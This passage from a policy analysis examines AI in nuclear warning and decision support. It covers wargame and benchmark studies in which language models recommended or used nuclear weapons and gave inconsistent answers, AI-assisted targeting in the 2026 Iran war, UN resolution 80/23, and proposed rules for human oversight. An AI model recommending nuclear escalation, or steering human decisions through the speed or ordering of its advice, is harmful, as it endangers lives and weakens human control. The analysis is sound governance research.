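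Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested single decisions on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and some of the wording. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

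The gap between 2 and 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues' figure is per answer and Payne's is per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, about 45 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45). To reach 95 per cent, the chance would have to be about 9 per cent per decision. The calculation treats decisions as independent, which they were not. The rest of the gap may come from the games, in which each model had an opponent, a memory of earlier moves and a contest to win.

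*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), an earlier paper by Payne, found that models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions across three English-language scenarios about international disputes. The paper suggests that the language of diplomacy prompted them to act like responsible statesmen, and calls the warnings from Rivera's study "overly simplistic". In Payne's study six months later, models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

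### From playing a leader to advising one

These results are weak evidence of how a language model would advise a real president. Payne's models were playing leaders, one of whom he had described as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and every game had a winner. Advising is a different job, and a model that uses a nuclear weapon in a game might still recommend caution to a person who asked it about a real crisis. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

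Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same choices. Human players who knew that nobody would die might also have used tactical weapons in most of Payne's games. A military also would not simply consult a public chatbot. Jensen and colleagues point out that a working system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might behave quite differently.

The findings about reliability are more useful, because inconsistent advice is a problem in any role. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question about escalation five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of them. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommended a nuclear threat one time in five in a given crisis, and five staff officers each asked it separately, there would be a 67 per cent chance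 that at least one got that recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). An officer who already favoured a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model agreed.

The military could adjust the software to give the same answer every time, but that would hide the uncertainty. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

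The rate of nuclear recommendations also varied by country. Averaged over all the models, it was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries, such as Pakistan, do threaten early nuclear use. But an American planner who used such a model to predict what North Korea would do might mistake a stereotype in the training data for a forecast, and prepare harsher options in response.

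Payne's deadline result is small but deserves attention for a similar reason. Nuclear alerts have deadlines, and someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would probably have judged it cautious.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The nearest case from real operations is the joint American and Israeli bombing of Iran in 2026. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly reduced targeting time. The New Republic credits AI-driven intelligence with helping to kill Iran's supreme leader and many of his senior commanders. Citing contracts and commanders' statements, it argues that the same technology is now coming to the nuclear arsenal.

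Faster targeting can weaken human review even if a person approves every strike. Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day. If analysts propose 100 targets a day, each target gets two hours of review. If software helps them propose 1,000, each gets 12 minutes. Reviewers have less time per target whenever the list grows faster than the staff. The time per target helps show whether reviewers are rebuilding the case for each strike or glancing at a list.

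On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Agahi, it killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. She cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

The deaths are much better established than AI's part in them. AI was used elsewhere in the campaign, but that does not prove that software proposed the school as a target. The software may have proposed it wrongly, and a reviewer may have approved the mistake. Analysts may have chosen the site without the software's help. The software may also have worked as designed on an old or wrong record that nobody checked, which comes closest to Agahi's warning. Only the first explanation would clearly be a case of people accepting a machine's bad advice. Telling these explanations apart would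 require the target's file, including who or what proposed the target, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took.

Planners write the main nuclear options in peacetime and, unlike in the Iran campaign, could spend months checking each target that software proposed. The risk is greater if commanders use AI to revise the options during a crisis, when reviewers would have as little time as they do in a fast bombing campaign.

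Good targeting software can also make an attack more tempting. The New Republic claims that military experts in both parties were so impressed by the precision of the opening strikes on Iran that they set aside the danger of escalation. This is a critic's account of other people's motives, but the mechanism is plausible. If software appears to have found nearly all of an enemy's missile launchers, a leader may start to think a first strike is feasible.

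### Whether better options could slow a crisis

Supporters expect AI advice to help leaders understand their choices better. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help them "understand escalation pathways", or how one step might lead to another, while people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. A planner could ask how Moscow might react to each option, or what a cautious adviser would add to the list. Such questions could help small staffs, which tend to stick to familiar ideas, especially under stress.

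The benchmark offers some support for this view. When models rejected the listed answers, they often combined options or attached conditions, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of their 40 alternatives had any nuclear element. Twelve clearly departed from the model's usual answer, eight of them towards restraint or cooperation. Models may therefore be more cautious when they write their own options than when they choose from a fixed list, though 40 answers is a very small sample.

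*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* suggests that language models can generate ideas without human emotion, but also notes that leaders in a crisis often need to put themselves in their opponent's place or slow events down. Payne suspects that fear restrained Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962, and that models reason about nuclear war without it. If he is right, the fear that supporters of these models regard as a bias may have prevented a war.

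The value of having more options also depends on when the leader receives them. Kennedy's advisers could have considered a longer list during their 43 hours of meetings. A president with seven minutes would have 84 seconds for each of five options, or 21 seconds for each of twenty. Software that proposes more options is therefore most useful in peacetime or in the early days of a crisis, when planners still have time to discard bad ideas and check the rest.

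During an alert, the option most likely to slow events is to wait and rely on the submarines that would survive an attack. A menu could list waiting beside the other options, with an estimate of how many warheads would remain. Planners could add this to the president's printed menu now, without AI, if they have not already.

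## Proposals to extend human control to warning and decision support

Most proposals for extending human control to warning and decision support require several governments to accept a common rule for the systems they keep most secret. The proposals range from a UN resolution to rules about what a single officer's screen should show. Any government could, however, add waiting to the options its leader is given without consulting other governments.

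### The UN resolution of December 2025

Mexico introduced the resolution on 30 October 2025 in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the session, the Mexican delegate assured other governments that the draft had no budget and created no new mechanism or process.

The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) as resolution 80/23 on 1 December. Its first operative paragraph demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including any that use AI. The American definition of NC3 includes the warning satellites, the radars and the computers behind them, so the demand extends well beyond the launch decision.

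Control over a system is a loose requirement, though. A commander who can switch off the warning software controls it, and an engineer who reads its error log every month oversees it, but neither can necessarily tell at minute four of Blair's timeline whether an alert is false.

In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to promise that their systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks them to tell other governments how they put the policies into practice, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Outsiders could check whether a state had published such a policy, but not whether its crews followed it. If "nuclear-weapon States" has the same meaning as in the NPT, the request covers only five of the nine countries with nuclear weapons.

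Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, write that the Assembly did not settle how to define human control, what qualifies as oversight, or how to hold anyone accountable for systems that governments won't describe. They still think the resolution matters because it gives states a place to keep discussing the subject.

The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The full Assembly voted 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. A few states without nuclear weapons also voted against. *First Committee Monitor*, a newsletter from the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, lists Argentina and Burundi among the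 eight opponents in committee.

The Assembly also passed a wider resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United Nations does not list France, Britain, China, India or Pakistan among the states that opposed it or abstained. These five accepted a UN text on military AI in general but not one about their own nuclear command systems.

### The reasons the nuclear states gave

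In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objects that the Assembly's text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The complaint is accurate, because the only benefits the text mentions concern disarmament, such as verifying that a country has dismantled its warheads, and not better warning. However, the text does not forbid any use of AI in warning.

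In the same statement, the three governments repeated their 2022 promise to keep human control over actions that inform a decision as well as those that execute it. The American signature is the most notable because the 2022 posture review came from the previous administration and Congress has since used narrower wording. As of October 2025, the United States still supported the broader promise, at least at the UN.

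Russia argued that the Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves, according to Mennesson and Harjani. Pakistan thought the text was too narrow, because AI creates nuclear risks outside NC3, and complained that it ignored differences in how states run and disclose these systems. India (2025) said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve NC3. It added that governments do not yet share an understanding of the concepts and that "a technology, as a whole, should not be stigmatized".

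Some of these objections would be easy to meet. One sentence acknowledging that AI could reduce false alarms would answer the three Western governments and part of India's complaint, though it might not change their votes. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That seems especially plausible for the United States, which, Klare reports, supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the wider one in 2025 on the grounds that it might lead to a "global governance regime". No redrafting would satisfy Russia, which objected to the forum rather than the wording.

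The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for the autumn 2026 session so the sponsors could submit a fuller text. India's position had barely changed. On 19 October 2026 its delegate told the First Committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This repeats the narrow pledge of human control over use and does not cover warning.

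### Defining the terms first

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 SIPRI paper by Su, Wan and colleagues, supports India's point about concepts. Governments broadly agree that humans should keep control, but they have not said which actions this covers. One government may take "human control" to mean a person in the loop, and another a person on the loop.

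Even the term "NC3" means different things in different countries. Su and colleagues write that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring and planning. Under these definitions, a demand for human control over NC3 would clearly cover an American warning radar, but a Chinese official could argue in good faith that it did not cover a Chinese one.

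Under one proposal, nuclear-armed states would identify, in pairs or larger groups, the attributes of AI systems that they find destabilizing. They would start with easy goals, then agree on principles for accountability and reliability testing, and later on safety standards. The talks could take place at the REAIM summits or in the working groups of a US-launched initiative on nuclear disarmament. No state would have to open a secret system to inspection, and outsiders could see whether a shared list of definitions was published.

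There is some common ground. In 2023 the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, published studies of how experts in Russia, China and other nuclear powers think about AI in nuclear command. Drawing on that work, Su and colleagues report a broad consensus among Russian experts that humans should stay at the centre of decisions on nuclear use. Chinese writers worry that American AI will find China's mobile missiles. Experts' views may differ from their governments', though, and a Russian researcher who favours human control may mean control over only the last step, the launch itself.

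Defining terms can also make agreement harder. Washington and Beijing were able to agree on the Lima sentence partly because neither had to define "control". If they had first needed to settle whether the word covers a duty officer's confidence rating, they might have published nothing.

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the November issue of Arms Control Today, calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A safeguard can fairly be called operational if two officers who read it separately would agree on whether a given screen or procedure breaks it. "Human control and oversight" does not meet that test, though "two kinds of sensor" comes close.

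### Fail-safe reviews that include AI

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a country's nuclear systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons as unlikely as possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that account for AI. Williams argues for these reviews on the grounds that debate has concentrated on nuclear command, while AI is also entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. Reviewers could trace a warning back through all of these areas, which a rule about launch authority would not cover.

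Such a review would first need a list of every program that handles an attack warning, including software that a military bought for another purpose. The Pentagon may not have one, since experts disagree about how far AI has entered NC3. Reviewers would also need security clearances, some knowledge of machine learning, and enough independence to report bad news.

Past cases moderately support this approach. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, senators and Congress's auditors gained access to NORAD, and NORAD fixed its line checks. But when Hawley warned about Patriot beforehand, in 1992, the Army did not act. A review that nobody has to answer may also be ignored, so requiring a written reply to each finding would probably help more than adding a reviewer.

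AI also makes a periodic review go out of date faster. If reviewers come every five years and developers retrain a model every month, the reviewers see one version in sixty. They could instead check how the developers test each new version, since the testing process changes more slowly than the model.

Other countries could see that a government had announced a review, and perhaps read an unclassified summary, but they could not judge how thorough the review was. Verification matters less here than it would for a limit on missiles, because a country that conducts a careless review bears much of the risk itself.

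### A moratorium on opaque models

A moratorium would go further. Governments would agree not to use opaque models, whose steps from data to output a person cannot follow, in missile warning or nuclear decision support. This would exclude most neural networks but could allow a formula with a few visible weights.

A ban on AI in nuclear warning and decision support is appealing because it would stop the practice before anyone came to depend on it. But breaches would be easier to detect in some countries than in others. The Pentagon advertises for software and its contractors publicize their sales, so an American breach might well become public, while a Russian or Chinese one probably would not. American officials would know this when deciding whether to sign.

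Deciding when to end a moratorium would also be hard. The natural condition is that the models have proved reliable, but developers can show this for test launches and not for a nuclear attack, so a moratorium with that condition would in effect be permanent.

Forbidding opaque software may also be a mistake, because a crew can sometimes check the output of a program whose workings nobody can explain. If a neural network flags a heat plume and shows the raw infrared image beside it, an officer can check its answer in seconds. A rule-based program that prints only "attack, high reliability" gives the officer nothing to check, even though its developers can easily explain how it works. The Soviet program that alarmed Petrov was closer to this second kind. A moratorium would therefore make more sense if it covered only opaque software whose output a crew cannot compare with anything else, which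 in warning would mostly mean fused scores.

### Technical rules and the failures they answer

Five more specific rules come up in various forms. Each one answers a failure from the earlier cases, and each leaves something uncaught.

| Rule | Failure it answers | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one warning channel free of machine learning | The false raids of 1979 and 1980, which officers caught through feeds that bypassed NORAD's computers | A fault in ordinary software that both channels share |
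| Require independent confirmation | The false missile of 2 April 2003, which two neighbouring Patriot batteries both reported | An attack that arrives before a second sensor can see it |
| Show uncertainty and sources | The 1983 alert with the highest reliability rating; RYAN reports that reached Moscow without sources | Data that carry the wrong label from the start |
| Train crews with failures | Patriot crews who had learned to trust the system without question | Failures that no trainer has imagined |
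| Bar AI-written launch recommendations | Burga's participants, who struck on a false AI warning | Steering through the choice and order of options |

NORAD had no machine learning in 1979, and a separate data path protected its officers. The rule about a channel without machine learning should therefore require separate software of any kind, and a channel with old code would satisfy it only if the two channels shared no other programs. The military would have to pay to maintain two sets of software. The older channel would also show many more false tracks, and a crew that saw hundreds of them a day might learn to ignore it. One solution is to keep it off the main screen and have crews open it only when the newer software raises an alert.

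Nuclear warning already has a rule for independent confirmation, called dual phenomenology. AI changes what counts as independent, because one program may come to interpret both satellite and radar data. An updated rule would count shared software, shared training data and perhaps a shared contractor as links between the two sensors.

Short warning times limit how widely the rule could apply. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. People cannot confirm a warning that quickly, so Pakistan might reasonably conclude that it needs more automation. It would probably see a rule written for countries separated by half an hour of missile flight time as impractical.

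Showing uncertainty and sources is easy in software, but a crew with three minutes can read only a few lines. The most useful lines would probably list which sensors had detected the object, which had searched the area without detecting it, and which were not working. The last item would have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who did not know that their friend-or-foe equipment had failed.

Training with failures is the only one of the five proposals that produces numbers. If supervisors insert false alarms into ordinary shifts without telling the crew, they can count how many the crew accepts. This gives an acceptance rate, which nobody could calculate for Patriot or for real nuclear alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, a squadron would have to reject 59 false alarms in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), which would take more than a year at one a week. Showing that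 the rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 in a row. Supervisors would also have to insert simulated attacks to detect crews that reject every alarm.

Testing crews would be dangerous if test data reached the live warning system, as it did in 1979 and 1980, so the tests should run on a copy of the system with no connection to the forces. Crews might then guess that they were being tested and try harder than usual, which would make the measured rate somewhat better than their usual rate.

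Of these proposals, governments might most readily accept a ban on AI-written launch recommendations, because it is so close to the launch decision they have already reserved for people. But a program that recommends nothing can still influence the choice by the order in which it lists the options. A better rule would require the commander who briefs the president to choose that order and give reasons that do not depend on a program's ranking. Supervisors could test this in exercises by removing the software's list and asking the commander to defend the advice. Planners could still use AI in peacetime to look for options they had missed.

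### Objections and replies

Supporters of AI in warning object that a broad ban would forbid tools that cut false alarms, such as the Space Force's filter. This is a good argument against such a ban, but hardly anyone has proposed one. Neither the five rules nor the UN resolution would stop the filter, though the wide version of the moratorium might. The objection also partly applies to the rules, since a second channel and a second look both take time and money that could go into better sensors.

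Secrecy is the harder problem, because inspectors can count missile silos but cannot enter a rival's warning centre and read its code. Even if they could, engineers might change the code the next day. A promise about warning software would therefore depend on trust between governments that have little trust in each other.

Part of the answer is that a country can inspect its own systems, as legislators and auditors did in 1980 with access that no foreign inspector would get. The incentives also differ from those in ordinary arms control. A country that secretly builds extra missiles gains an advantage over its rival, whereas one that secretly removes its own crew's second source of information mainly makes itself more likely to be misled. However, Su and colleagues describe a wish to respond at machine speed, which might lead a government to see a human check as a delay worth cutting. Its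 neighbours would share the consequences of a mistake and have no way to foresee it.

Critics also point out that there is no agreed line between older automation and AI. Mennesson and Harjani count only systems trained on large datasets as AI, while the experts at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop included rule-based programs. Under the first definition, a rule about AI would not have covered any of the computers involved in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

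A rule could avoid the question of what counts as AI by applying to any program that hides, sorts or combines attack-warning data, whether engineers wrote its instructions or a neural network learned them. Such a rule would also cover a great deal of old code, which someone would have to examine. That examination may be an advantage of the rule, given the old code's poor record.

The last objection is political. China accepted the narrow Lima sentence but did not sign the broader Seoul blueprint, so if other governments insist on the broader version, they may end up with neither.

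But the UN vote is weaker evidence for this objection than it first appears. France, Britain and the United States rejected the resolution while repeating a promise that already covers actions informing a decision, so the breadth of the text was not the reason they gave. Governments that want more can also write a second text without reopening the Lima sentence. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit, and the same would probably be true of any second text. These problems would limit the technical rules less, because each country can adopt them alone and would benefit even if its rivals did not adopt them.

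### A sample clause for warning

It is easier to judge these arguments against an actual sentence. A first attempt might read:

> No warning of nuclear attack will reach the national leader unless a human has confirmed it.

How strict this is depends on what "confirmed" means. If it means that an officer has pressed a key, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have complied. If it means that a second kind of sensor has detected the missiles, the requirement would forbid the American procedure in Blair's timeline, in which officers notify the president several minutes before radars can detect the missiles. That would leave the president less time, and no American government would accept it.

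A second attempt regulates what the officer may claim and leaves the call alone:

> An officer may report a nuclear attack to the national leader as confirmed only after comparing data from two different kinds of sensor, on displays that share no software. Until then, the officer must describe any warning as unconfirmed and name the sensors that support it.

The clause does not mention AI, so nobody has to define it. The table shows how it would apply.

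| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A neural network classifies a satellite detection as a missile, and an officer calls the president at minute four | Permitted, if the officer says "unconfirmed, satellite only" |
| The main screen shows one fused score, with separate satellite and radar displays beside it | Permitted; the officer may confirm from the separate displays |
| The officer can see only the fused score | The officer may not report the attack as confirmed |
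| Two radars of the same type report the same missile | The officer may not report the attack as confirmed |
| The officer judges the alert false and reports a malfunction, as Petrov did | Permitted |
| The president orders a launch on an unconfirmed warning | Permitted |
| Software hides a track that it considers false | The clause does not apply |
| Software predicts that an enemy is preparing to attack, or drafts the options | The clause does not apply |

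In Blair's timeline, the president would receive confirmation of an attack between minutes ten and fifteen at the earliest, leaving two to seven minutes to decide. For a missile from a nearby submarine, confirmation might never come. The clause permits a launch on an unconfirmed warning for that reason, and because an enemy might begin an attack by blinding the satellites. If the clause forbade such a launch, an enemy who disabled one kind of sensor could prevent any retaliation until the warheads landed. Some arms control advocates would still want that prohibition, since a country with submarines at sea could retaliate later. But it would mean giving up launch on warning, which several governments would refuse to do.

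The clause might also make crews more likely to pass on doubtful alerts, because reporting one as "unconfirmed" would be easy. Petrov had to report either an attack or a malfunction, and he took responsibility for reporting a malfunction. Given a third option, a more cautious man might have passed the alert on as unconfirmed, leaving Soviet leaders who feared a first strike to judge it. The clause would lower the share of false warnings that reach leaders as certainties, but it might raise the share that reach them at all. That could reduce the overall risk when leaders are calm but increase it in a year like 1983. A government could test the effect on crews by trying both sets of instructions in exercises.

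Hidden tracks are the largest gap. The clause covers false alarms and does nothing about a real launch that software has filtered out. An extra sentence could help:

> Crews must be able to recall any track that software has hidden, and officers who did not work that shift will review the hidden tracks afterwards.

The review is practical. If the Space Force's filter hid 80 per cent of some 6,500 potential missile events a month, it would hide about 5,200. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 173 hours, roughly one officer's working month. The review would come too late to help if the filter missed a launch during an attack, but it would show whether the filter was discarding missile tests, so that engineers could fix it.

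To comply, the United States would have to show that satellite and radar data reach the officer by separate routes. The communications processor described in STRATCOM's 2011 manual handled both, so unless the military has since replaced it, officers would need another display that bypasses it. SAC had such direct feeds in 1980. Countries with only one kind of warning sensor could never confirm an attack under the clause. The number of such countries may be falling. According to Su and colleagues, China is building a network of both satellites and radars, and India has reportedly been negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia.

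A rival could not verify these measures from satellite photographs. American and Chinese officers could show each other a mock-up with invented data. This would show that each side understood the rule, but not that either side followed it. A domestic auditor could check compliance by tracing the cables and code, reading the exercise logs and asking a duty officer to point to the second display.
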